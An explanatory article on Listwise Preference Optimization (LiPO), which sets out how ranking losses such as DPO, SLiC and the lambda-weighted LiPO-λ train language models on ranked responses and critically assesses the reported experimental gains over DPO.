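# Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO): aligning language models by learning to rank

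## How can aligning a language model be treated as a ranking problem?

Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO) is a framework for aligning language models, or training them to give the responses that people prefer. It takes its method from web search, where a search engine learns to order documents for a query. In LiPO, a language model learns from several responses to one prompt, ordered from better to worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) introduced the framework in *LiPO* in February 2024. All twelve authors worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind. The final version, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The name LiPO covers both the general framework, which includes several older training methods, and LiPO-λ, a new method within it.

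### From human preferences to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is called the policy. After training a model on large amounts of raw text, developers usually train it further on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model imitates these examples, but they don't show which of two passable answers people prefer. Preference data provide this information. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$.

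Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a number $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

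A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. RLHF works, but it needs a lot of compute and memory. The model has to generate text throughout training, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that the extra reward and value networks can each be about as large as the policy.

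Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, reaches the same objective without reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

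$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)\big].$$

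Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser. A response's score $s$ is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every score is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. A pair's loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

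The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely, provided the probability of the less preferred one falls by a larger factor. Each score measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, so the model may still seldom produce the top-scoring response in a list.

### Learning to rank

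Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that trains models to order items. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the step that moved search from hand-made scoring formulas to functions learned from labelled data. Each training example is a query with a set of documents, each labelled for relevance. The model learns to score each document, and the search engine sorts the documents by score.

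Losses for this task come in three kinds. A pointwise loss treats each document alone, for example by squaring the difference between its score and its label. This is simple, but a model can predict labels fairly closely and still put two neighbouring documents in the wrong order. A pairwise loss takes two documents for the same query and is large when the less relevant one has the higher score. A listwise loss depends on the whole list, so it can, for example, penalize a mistake at the top of a results page more than the same mistake at the bottom.

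Comparisons also have a practical appeal, which search researchers noticed long before language models. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims wanted to train a search engine on its users' clicks. A click is a poor measure of absolute relevance, because people click on the most promising of the links they see. But it does reveal a preference, since someone who reads down the page and clicks on the third link but not the second has presumably seen both and judged the third more relevant. Preference data for language models rest on a similar idea. Zhao and colleagues had their raters compare two summaries because they considered this more reliable than rating each one separately.

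LiPO applies learning to rank to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. The score $s$ of a response is its implicit reward. A search engine sorts existing documents by score, but a trained language model writes a new response, so LiPO uses ranking only to train the policy.

### Why lists, and how LiPO uses them

DPO trains on pairs of responses, but preference data are often collected as longer lists. Much of an annotator's effort goes into reading the prompt, and after reading it once, they can judge several responses. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt to speed up collection. Each ranking therefore produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same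 message for the open dataset released with *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023).

The InstructGPT team found that when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass, because comparisons from the same prompt are closely correlated. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training batch prevented this. It also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

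Ranked lists are even easier to collect when a reward model does the judging. Sampling eight responses takes little more than running the language model eight times, and the reward model can then rank them without an annotator.

The framework itself is short. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a list of $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and a label $\psi_k$ between 0 and 1 for each response, with higher labels for better responses. The policy supplies the scores:

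$$s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)}.$$

Training then minimises the average of some ranking loss $l$ over the $N$ prompts in the dataset:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} l\big(\psi^{(n)}, \mathbf{s}^{(n)}\big),$$

where $\psi^{(n)}$ and $\mathbf{s}^{(n)}$ are the labels and scores of the responses to prompt number $n$.

The labels stay fixed throughout training, while the scores change with the policy. Any function that turns $K$ labels and $K$ scores into a single number can serve as $l$, so the losses from two decades of search literature are candidates.

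Some ranking losses suit this purpose better than others. The implicit reward differs from the underlying reward by $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is constant for a given prompt but varies between prompts. This constant cancels in a loss built on differences between scores for the same prompt, but it affects a pointwise loss. For example, the squared error $(\psi_k - s_k)^2$ is lowest when the score equals the label. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Google's experiments, a middling label of 0.5 then corresponds to a response about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, a target that nothing in the preference data supports.

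Google's main pipeline starts with two trained models, a fine-tuned model that serves as the reference policy and a pairwise reward model. The reward model takes a prompt with two responses, A and B, and outputs a letter. The probability it gives to "A" estimates the chance that people would prefer response A. The researchers randomly swapped the order of the responses in its training data to keep it from favouring whichever came first.

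The fine-tuned model generates $K$ responses to each prompt, and the reward model compares all of them with each other. Liu and colleagues then set each label to the response's average probability of winning:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y_k \succ y_i).$$

The sum includes the comparison of a response with itself, which counts as one half. Suppose that three responses A, B and C have these estimated probabilities: A beats B with 0.8, A beats C with 0.9, and B beats C with 0.6. Then

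$$\psi_A = \tfrac{0.5+0.8+0.9}{3} \approx 0.73, \qquad \psi_B = \tfrac{0.2+0.5+0.6}{3} \approx 0.43, \qquad \psi_C = \tfrac{0.1+0.4+0.5}{3} \approx 0.33.$$

Labels made this way rate each response only against the others in its list. If the two probabilities for each pair add up to one, the average label is one half, whether the list contains eight excellent responses or eight bad ones. When humans have ranked the responses, each probability becomes 1 or 0, and three responses get labels of 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17. The even spacing comes only from the formula, since a ranking does not show how much better one response is than the next.

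Once the labels are in place, the policy trains offline, learning from the stored responses without generating new ones. The reward model therefore runs only during preparation, but the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the list size, from 28 for a list of 8 to 120 for a list of 16. The knockout tournament in SLiC-HF needs only $K-1$ comparisons for a list of $K$ responses, or 7 for a list of 8, but it leaves most pairs uncompared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the quadratic growth and suggest that future work might reconstruct the labels from a subset of comparisons.

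In Google's main LiPO experiments, a reward model supplies every label, including the labels for the DPO baselines. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with "eliminating the need for explicit reward modeling", which is true of the loss and of DPO as Rafailov and colleagues first described it, where the winners and losers come straight from human choices. In the LiPO experiments, the reward model's mistakes go into training. On held-out human preferences, it picked the same winner as the annotators 73.2% of the time for summaries and 69.8% for assistant dialogue. Some of its disagreement with the annotators must reflect disagreement among people, since the InstructGPT paper cites agreement of about 73% between researchers in earlier work on summaries.

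### DPO and SLiC as lists of two

The link to older methods is clearest when each list has only two responses. Take the pairwise logistic loss, which adds up one term for every pair in which $y_i$ has a higher label than $y_j$:

$$l(\psi,\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big).$$

With $K = 2$ and no tie there is exactly one such pair, the winner and the loser, so the sum shrinks to a single term. Since $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$,

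$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\big) = -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

The right-hand side is the DPO loss for that pair.

This logistic loss goes back to RankNet, a neural network for ranking that Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, tested on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine. According to Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective on the project, it was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company shipped in its web search. For a pair with score difference $o = s_i - s_j$, the RankNet cost is

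$$C = -\bar{P}\,o + \log(1 + e^{o}),$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the target probability that item $i$ belongs above item $j$. Setting $\bar{P} = 1$ gives $\log(1+e^{-o})$, the same term as in DPO. RankNet's version is more general, because it also accepts uncertain preferences. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, a target of 0.6 gives a cost with its minimum at a modest score gap of about 0.4. DPO treats the majority's choice as certain, and its loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

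Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) corresponds to a different pairwise loss, the hinge:

$$l(\psi,\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \max\big(0,\ 1 - (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

With two responses this again leaves one term, $\max(0, 1 - (s_w - s_l))$, which is normalised SLiC. Its ancestor is RankSVM, the method that Joachims built for his click data. RankSVM looks for a scoring function that puts each preferred document at least 1 above its rival, and it adds any shortfall to the quantity it minimises. The shortfall for a pair is exactly the hinge term. Once the gap reaches 1 the pair contributes nothing more, whereas the logistic loss always keeps some pull.

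The word "normalised" matters, because the original SLiC does not fit the framework. The loss in SLiC-HF, the version of SLiC for human preferences, is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x).$$

This loss uses raw log-probabilities with a margin $\delta$ and no reference policy. The last term is a regulariser that rewards the model for keeping a target text likely. This keeps the model close to the fine-tuned model without holding a second copy of the weights in memory.

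In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made both changes that lead to the normalised form. They divided each probability by the reference policy's and dropped the regulariser after finding that it brought no significant improvement. Tianqi Liu, the first author, later led the LiPO paper.

Dividing by the reference policy changes which pairs the model learns from. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the winning response a log-probability of −40 and the losing one −60. With a margin of 1, SLiC's original hinge term is already zero, so the pair has no effect. If the values are swapped, the term starts at 21, and the model has to overcome a large initial difference that may mostly reflect the lengths of the two texts. In normalised SLiC, both pairs start with a score gap of zero and a loss of 1, so the loss depends on how far the policy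 has moved since fine-tuning. The LiPO abstract lists "DPO and SLiC" as special cases at list size two, but the paper proves this for SLiC only in the normalised form.

With more than two responses, each of the two losses is summed over all pairs. The logistic version is all-pairs DPO, and a list of eight responses without ties contributes 28 terms of equal weight. In the example with A, B and C, the labels of A and B differ by 0.30 and those of B and C by 0.10, but a given score gap adds the same amount to the loss for either pair.

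## How does LiPO-λ decide which pairs of responses matter most?

LiPO-λ keeps the logistic loss of all-pairs DPO but multiplies each pair's term by a weight. A pair gets more weight when its two responses have very different labels, and when swapping them would change the top of the model's current ranking. Liu and colleagues took this weighting method from web search, where it was one of several methods for learning from a list.

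### Pointwise, softmax and list-MLE losses

Two of the alternatives are pointwise, the squared error $\sum_k (\psi_k - s_k)^2$ and a sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss treats $\sigma(s_k)$ as a prediction of the label:

$$l(\psi,\mathbf{s}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\psi_k\log\sigma(s_k) + (1-\psi_k)\log(1-\sigma(s_k))\big].$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(s_k) = \psi_k$. A label of 0.5 then corresponds to a score of zero, so an average response stays as likely as it was under the reference policy, unlike with squared error. But at $\beta = 0.05$, a response labeled 0.6 must still become about 3,300 times as likely as before, regardless of the other responses in the list.

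The softmax loss converts labels and scores into shares of the list and compares the two sets of shares:

$$l(\psi,\mathbf{s}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The LiPO paper prints this formula without the minus sign, and minimising that version would drive the shares apart. The sign is included in *Ranking Losses*, the documentation for Rax, the open-source library Google used to compute its losses. With labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the three responses have shares of about 56%, 38% and 6%. Liu and colleagues note that softmax works best when only a few items in a list are relevant, as in click records. Responses sampled from one fine-tuned model are usually all plausible, so their labels look quite different from click records.

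List-MLE goes further and fits the entire ranking. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^{s}$. If $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the response with the $k$-th highest label, the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct ranking:

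$$l(\psi,\mathbf{s}) = -\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}}.$$

The formula becomes the DPO loss when there are two responses, because there is only one real choice. With more responses, it is listwise DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived but did not test.

### What the older losses leave out

One of Liu and colleagues' two complaints about existing methods is that pairwise losses ignore the rest of the list. In all-pairs DPO, the term for two responses depends only on their own scores, so it is the same whether they rank first and second or seventh and eighth. The full set of pairs still determines the order completely, but all-pairs DPO has no way to treat some ranking mistakes as worse than others.

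LiPO also criticizes most methods for using only the order of the labels, not their sizes. It compares a list labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) with one labelled (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). All-pairs DPO and listwise DPO treat the two lists identically, although the responses in the second are nearly equal in quality. LiPO-λ converts each label into a gain, $2^{\psi}-1$. The difference in gain between the top and bottom responses is about 0.979 in the first list and 0.020 in the second, so that pair gets roughly fifty times as much weight in the first list.

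The example is somewhat extreme, because when labels are average win probabilities, as in Google's pipeline, the best of three responses can't score above 0.83. But pairs with a larger gap between their labels still get more weight, and there is a plausible justification for this. Labels near 0.5 often mean that the reward model barely distinguishes the responses, which makes the pair a poor training example. However, the same weighting also gives more influence to the reward model's confident mistakes. It adds little when people have only ranked the responses, because the labels are then assigned at even intervals.

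The paper also objects that existing methods force an order on responses with tied labels. This is true of list-MLE, for which Rax recommends breaking ties at random, but the pairwise losses already leave out tied pairs.

Their second complaint names Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), an earlier method for learning from ranked lists, and the paper states that PRO is equivalent to listwise DPO. The original method is different. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, do use the list-MLE formula, but the score they put into it is the average log-probability per token:

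$$r_\pi(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

PRO's score uses no reference policy and, unlike listwise DPO, divides by the length of the response. PRO also adds a fine-tuning loss on the best response, with a weight of 0.05 for rankings of two responses and 0.2 for rankings of three. The proof in the LiPO paper compares list-MLE only with the formula in the DPO paper, not with PRO.

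Nor does PRO always ignore label sizes. Song and colleagues raise much the same objection to their own basic formula, which penalizes a slightly worse response as heavily as a much worse one. Their remedy uses a reward model $r_\phi$. When response $y^k$ competes with a worse response $y^i$, they divide the score of $y^i$ by a temperature

$$\mathcal{T}_k^i = \frac{1}{r_\phi(x,y^k)-r_\phi(x,y^i)},$$

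and they divide the score of $y^k$ by the smallest of these temperatures. A large reward gap gives a low temperature and a strong contrast. Song and colleagues report that this change improved results significantly when they trained without the fine-tuning loss, and gave some gains with it. The baseline that Google labels "DPO_PL (PRO)" is therefore a test of listwise DPO, and says little about PRO as its inventors built it.

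### From DCG to the lambda weight

The weight in LiPO-λ comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality. People read search results from the top, so DCG gives a good document more credit the higher it stands. If $\tau_i$ is the rank of response $i$ when the list is sorted by current score, with 1 at the top, then

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{D(\tau_i)}, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1, \qquad D(\tau) = \log_2(1+\tau).$$

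$G_i$ is the gain and $D$ is the discount. With a base-2 logarithm, a response in first place counts for all of its gain, one in second place for 0.63 of it, one in third for 0.5 and one in eighth for 0.32. Liu and colleagues do not specify the base, but changing it would multiply every weight by the same constant.

The exponential gain favors the best responses less in LiPO than it favors the best documents in search. Search datasets often grade documents from 0 to 4, which gives gains from 0 to 15, so the best documents dominate. LiPO's labels lie between 0 and 1, where the gain is nearly linear. Raising a label from 0.9 to 1 adds less than twice as much gain as raising it from 0 to 0.1.

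DCG itself is a poor training target. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so DCG does not change and its gradient is zero. When two responses do change places, DCG jumps. LambdaRank, which Christopher Burges, Robert Ragno and Quoc Le introduced in 2006 as a successor to RankNet, gets around this by using the jumps as weights. For each pair, it asks how much DCG would change if the two items swapped places and everything else stayed put. That change is the lambda weight:

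$$\Delta_{i,j} = \big|D(\tau_i)^{-1}-D(\tau_j)^{-1}\big|\,\big|G_i-G_j\big|.$$

The LiPO-λ loss multiplies each logistic term by this weight:

$$l(\psi,\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{i,j}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

With every weight set to 1, the formula is all-pairs DPO. It still adds up pairs, but Liu and colleagues call the method listwise because each weight depends on the ranks of the pair's two responses, and those ranks depend on every score in the list. The discount makes a large difference in longer lists, where a pair in first and second place weighs about twenty times as much as a pair in seventh and eighth with the same gap in gain.

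The ranks come from the policy's current scores, so the weights change during training. According to the Rax documentation, sorting has no gradient, so each update treats the weights as fixed numbers and the policy learns only through the logistic terms. At the start of training, all the responses are tied with a score of zero. Rax then ranks them in their stored order, or randomly if the user chooses that option, so the first weights partly reflect an arbitrary order.

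### A worked example

Suppose responses A, B and C have labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Partway through training, their scores are 0.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the ranking is B, C, A, with the best response last.

The gains are 0.866 for A, 0.516 for B and 0.072 for C. DCG is therefore

$$\frac{0.516}{1}+\frac{0.072}{1.585}+\frac{0.866}{2}\approx 0.994.$$

Swapping A and B would put the best response first and raise DCG to 1.169. The difference, 0.175, is the weight of that pair. The other two weights follow in the same way:

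| Pair | Gap in gain | Gap in discount | Lambda weight | Logistic loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.913 | 0.160 |
| A over C | 0.794 | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.798 | 0.083 |
| B over C | 0.444 | 0.369 | 0.164 | 0.598 | 0.098 |
| Total | | | | 2.309 | 0.341 |

The "gap in discount" is the difference between the two values of $1/D$. A and C have the largest difference in labels but the smallest weight, because A is ranked third and C second, and the discount changes fairly little between those ranks. Swapping them would improve DCG by only 0.104. Swapping A with B, which is ranked first, would improve it much more.

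The relative weights of the pairs matter more than the total loss. The pair A and B makes up 40% of the unweighted loss and 47% of the weighted one, while the share of A and C falls from 35% to 24%. The drop in the total from 2.309 to 0.341 does not mean that LiPO-λ learns less, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant acts much like changing the learning rate. Adafactor, the optimiser in Google's experiments, also largely cancels the effect of that constant by scaling its updates relative to the size of recent gradients.

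Both losses raise A's score and lower B's and C's, but these shifts increase B's share of the downward push from about 13% with equal weights to 19% with lambda weights. C receives the rest. B is a fairly good response, but its share rises because it holds the rank A should have.

The weights change as soon as the order does:

| Current ranking | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
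| B, C, A | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.164 |
| B, A, C | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.222 |
| A, B, C | 0.129 | 0.397 | 0.058 |

Once the ranking is correct, A and C have by far the largest weight of any pair. A pair can therefore have a large weight even when the model already orders it correctly, because the weight reflects how much the order matters. The logistic term determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart, with less force the further apart they already are.

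### Lists of two

With only two responses, one is always first and the other second, so the discount part of the weight is always about 0.369. The loss becomes

$$0.369\,\big|G_w-G_l\big|\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}\big),$$

which is the DPO loss weighted by the gap in gain. It matches DPO, up to a constant factor, only if that gap is the same for every prompt. This happens when the labels come from human choices, since the winner's label is then always 0.75 and the loser's 0.25.

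When a reward model supplies the labels, the gap in gain between two responses depends on how confident the model is. If it gives the winner a 55% chance of being preferred, the labels are 0.525 and 0.475, and the gap is 0.049. At 95%, the gap is 0.443, so the pair counts about nine times as much. LiPO-λ can therefore differ from DPO even at list size two.

### LambdaRank or LambdaLoss?

Liu and colleagues say that LiPO-λ builds on LambdaLoss, a framework that Wang, Li and colleagues presented in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (2018). But its weight comes from LambdaRank, which Wang, Li and colleagues explain and then try to improve.

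LambdaRank had worked well in practice for years, and its tree-based version, LambdaMART, won a ranking competition run by Yahoo. But nobody knew what loss LambdaRank was minimising, because its weights kept changing. Wang and colleagues showed that it alternates between ranking the items by their current scores and improving those scores while the ranking and weights are held fixed. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that converges to a local minimum of a well-defined loss.

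They also found that this loss is only loosely connected to DCG. The loss is an upper bound on a cost that is itself at least as large as the DCG shortfall, which is the DCG lost because some items do not count in full. In the worked example, the shortfall is 0.46 and the larger cost is 0.57. Lowering the loss tends to improve the ranking, but the loss can fall while DCG stays the same.

To get a tighter bound, Wang and colleagues kept the gap in gain and replaced the discount part with one that depends only on the distance $d$ between the two ranks:

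$$\left|\frac{1}{D(d)}-\frac{1}{D(d+1)}\right|.$$

This weight is larger for pairs of close neighbours. In the example, it is 0.046 for A and B, 0.293 for A and C, and 0.164 for B and C, so A and C, the pair with the smallest weight under LambdaRank, now has the largest.

The tighter bound did not always produce better rankings. On WEB30K, a large set of search queries from Microsoft, Wang and colleagues measured DCG over the top five results as a percentage of the best possible value. In one software library, the new weight scored 44.94 against LambdaMART's 44.12. In a stronger library, it overfitted and scored 50.08 against LambdaMART's 50.74. With LambdaMART's settings, it reached 98.74 on the training queries, compared with 64.23 for LambdaMART. A mixture of the two weights did best, at 51.21.

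Rax offers both weights. Its function `dcg_lambdaweight` matches the formula in the LiPO paper, while `dcg2_lambdaweight`, which the documentation labels "lambdaloss", computes the newer one. Anyone who reimplements LiPO-λ and goes by the name of the loss could easily pick the wrong function and train with a different method.

### What a higher DCG means for a language model

The theory behind the lambda loss supports a weaker claim than the LiPO paper's statement that the loss "can optimize the DCG metric". Before 2018, the evidence came from empirical tests of whether LambdaRank's solutions were local optima. The later proof guarantees only a local minimum of a loose bound, for a procedure that fully improves the scores before ranking again. LiPO-λ recomputes the ranks at every update of a large neural network, so even that guarantee applies only loosely.

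It is also unclear whether DCG is the right goal. In search, DCG measures how useful a ranking is to the person reading it, but nobody sees the ranking that a language model assigns to its training responses. Caring most about the top of the list seems reasonable because the model will produce only one answer, but this is an argument by analogy. Liu and colleagues also cite a theorem that DCG-type measures can consistently identify the better of two substantially different ranking functions, but it doesn't extend to the quality of the text that a model writes.

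A policy can reach the highest possible DCG while barely changing. If A, B and C had scores of 0.002, 0.001 and 0, the ranking would be perfect, but at $\beta = 0.05$ A would be only 4% more likely than under the reference policy, and B only 2%. Any larger change in behaviour comes from the logistic terms, which keep widening the gaps after the order is right.

Training is also offline, so as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model, it generates unranked responses that the loss has no direct information about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest sampling new lists from the policy during training.

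## How much better than DPO was LiPO-λ in Google's own experiments?

LiPO-λ beat all-pairs DPO on every measure Google reported, but its lead in the automatic tests was only about one to three percentage points. In the abstract of the final version, Liu and colleagues write that the method outperforms DPO variants and SLiC "by a clear margin". That is fair for the reward model's scores, one of four tests with a separate judge model, and one of three human evaluations. Most of the other leads are small enough that chance could explain them.

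### Models, data and the DPO baseline

The experiments date from 2024 and use small models from T5, an older Google model family. The main policy, T5-large, has 770 million parameters, and a larger policy, T5-XXL, has 11 billion. The reward model is another T5-XXL.

The models learned two tasks. In the first, they summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has 117,000 fine-tuning examples and 93,000 human preferences between summaries. In the second, they continued conversations from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with the responses annotators preferred as the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuned model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model labelled them. Training then took about a day on 32 of Google's TPU-v3 chips.

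Liu and colleagues compared LiPO-λ with a stronger DPO baseline than usual. Researchers often train DPO on a single pair per prompt, but here it learned from every pair in the list, which improved its results. LiPO-λ used the same responses, labels and value of β (0.05), so the comparison separates the effect of the lambda weight from any gain DPO got from the longer lists.

The paper says that the pairwise methods used "all 64 pairs". Sixty-four is the number of cells in an eight-by-eight table of win probabilities, which pairs each response with itself and counts every other pair twice. The loss uses at most the 28 distinct pairs.

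All the losses used the same learning rate and β, and the paper describes no separate tuning for each. This keeps the comparison simple but may put some losses at a disadvantage. For example, the squared-error loss won only 49.43% of its summary comparisons according to the reward model, partly because its targets are extreme at this β.

### The reward model's verdict

Both automatic measures compare a trained model's response with the reference answer in the dataset. The proxy reward win rate uses the reward model as the judge, while AutoSxS uses PaLM 2, a larger Google language model. The table gives win rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

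| Policy | Method | TL;DR, proxy reward | TL;DR, AutoSxS | Dialogue, proxy reward | Dialogue, AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | LiPO-λ | 90.60 ± 0.65 | 68.26 ± 1.05 | 92.60 ± 0.62 | 47.90 ± 0.98 |
| T5-large | All-pairs DPO | 88.52 ± 0.74 | 67.09 ± 1.17 | 91.11 ± 0.66 | 44.80 ± 1.00 |
| T5-large | Listwise DPO | 88.27 ± 0.76 | 67.13 ± 1.08 | 90.61 ± 0.72 | 43.25 ± 1.02 |
| T5-large | Normalised SLiC | 87.23 ± 0.78 | 67.16 ± 1.15 | 89.68 ± 0.72 | 42.07 ± 1.01 |
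| T5-XXL | LiPO-λ | 97.32 ± 0.36 | 83.79 ± 0.88 | 98.27 ± 0.29 | 69.81 ± 0.91 |
| T5-XXL | All-pairs DPO | 96.22 ± 0.43 | 82.38 ± 0.85 | 97.48 ± 0.34 | 68.81 ± 0.94 |
| T5-XXL | Listwise DPO | 96.00 ± 0.45 | 81.96 ± 0.92 | 97.28 ± 0.37 | 68.84 ± 0.91 |

The remaining losses did much worse than the four best, which scored close together. With T5-large, softmax reached 58.60% on TL;DR and 28.87% on dialogue in AutoSxS, and the two pointwise losses scored lower still. Model size mattered far more than the choice among the four best losses. Moving from T5-large to T5-XXL raised the AutoSxS win rate of all-pairs DPO by 15 points on TL;DR and 24 on dialogue.

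On proxy reward, LiPO-λ leads all-pairs DPO by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and the intervals do not overlap in any of the four comparisons. "A clear margin" describes these results fairly if it means the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts.

However, the reward model is not an independent judge, because it supplied the training labels and the researchers also used it to choose which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to evaluate. A policy that copies the reward model's mistakes therefore scores higher. The two judges differ greatly on dialogue, where the T5-large LiPO-λ response beat the reference answer 92.60% of the time according to the reward model but only 47.90% of the time according to PaLM 2. All-pairs DPO shows a similar gap, so using the reward model as the judge doesn't obviously favour either method. Its comparison of the two methods mainly shows that LiPO-λ is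 better at producing responses that the reward model scores highly, which doesn't necessarily make them better answers.

The choice of checkpoint may also inflate the scores. The paper describes only training and validation data, so the researchers probably chose checkpoints and measured final results on the same prompts. This would raise every method's score a little, with the largest increases where results fluctuate between checkpoints.

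### A separate judge

AutoSxS provides a more independent evaluation because the model it uses, PaLM 2, had no part in the labels or the choice of checkpoint. Given a few worked examples, it compares two responses and either chooses one or rates them the same. The researchers average its judgments on each pair and count a win or a loss only when the average favors one response strongly enough.

The leads are less certain here because the intervals for LiPO-λ and all-pairs DPO overlap in three of the four comparisons. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two methods are equally good, though. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question, then computing an interval for the average difference. Models tend to score poorly on the same questions, and the paired calculation removes this shared variation.

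Liu and colleagues give no paired intervals. A rough substitute is to treat the two published win rates as independent, which probably makes the intervals too wide:

| Policy and task | Lead of LiPO-λ over all-pairs DPO in AutoSxS | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | 1.17 points | −0.40 to 2.74 |
| T5-large, dialogue | 3.10 points | 1.70 to 4.50 |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | 1.41 points | 0.19 to 2.63 |
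| T5-XXL, dialogue | 1.00 point | −0.31 to 2.31 |

Only the lead on dialogue with T5-large is clear by this measure. The interval for the T5-XXL lead on TL;DR barely excludes zero, and the intervals for the other two leads include it, although a paired test might change that. LiPO-λ was ahead in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real but small improvement.

These intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. The paper gives one result for each method in each setting, and retraining with a different random seed could produce a slightly different model. An effect of one point could be smaller than this variation.

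The first preprint gave the same AutoSxS win rates on dialogue as the final version but wider intervals, with ±1.70 rather than ±0.98 for LiPO-λ. If every comparison is a simple win or loss, the wider interval corresponds to about 3,300 prompts and the narrower one to about 10,000. Testing thousands more prompts would be unlikely to leave the win rates unchanged to two decimal places, so the researchers may have recalculated the intervals from the same results. Even with the wider intervals, LiPO-λ's 3.10-point lead over all-pairs DPO on dialogue with T5-large would exceed the margin of error for the difference, which would be about 2.4 points if the DPO interval was about as wide as LiPO-λ's.

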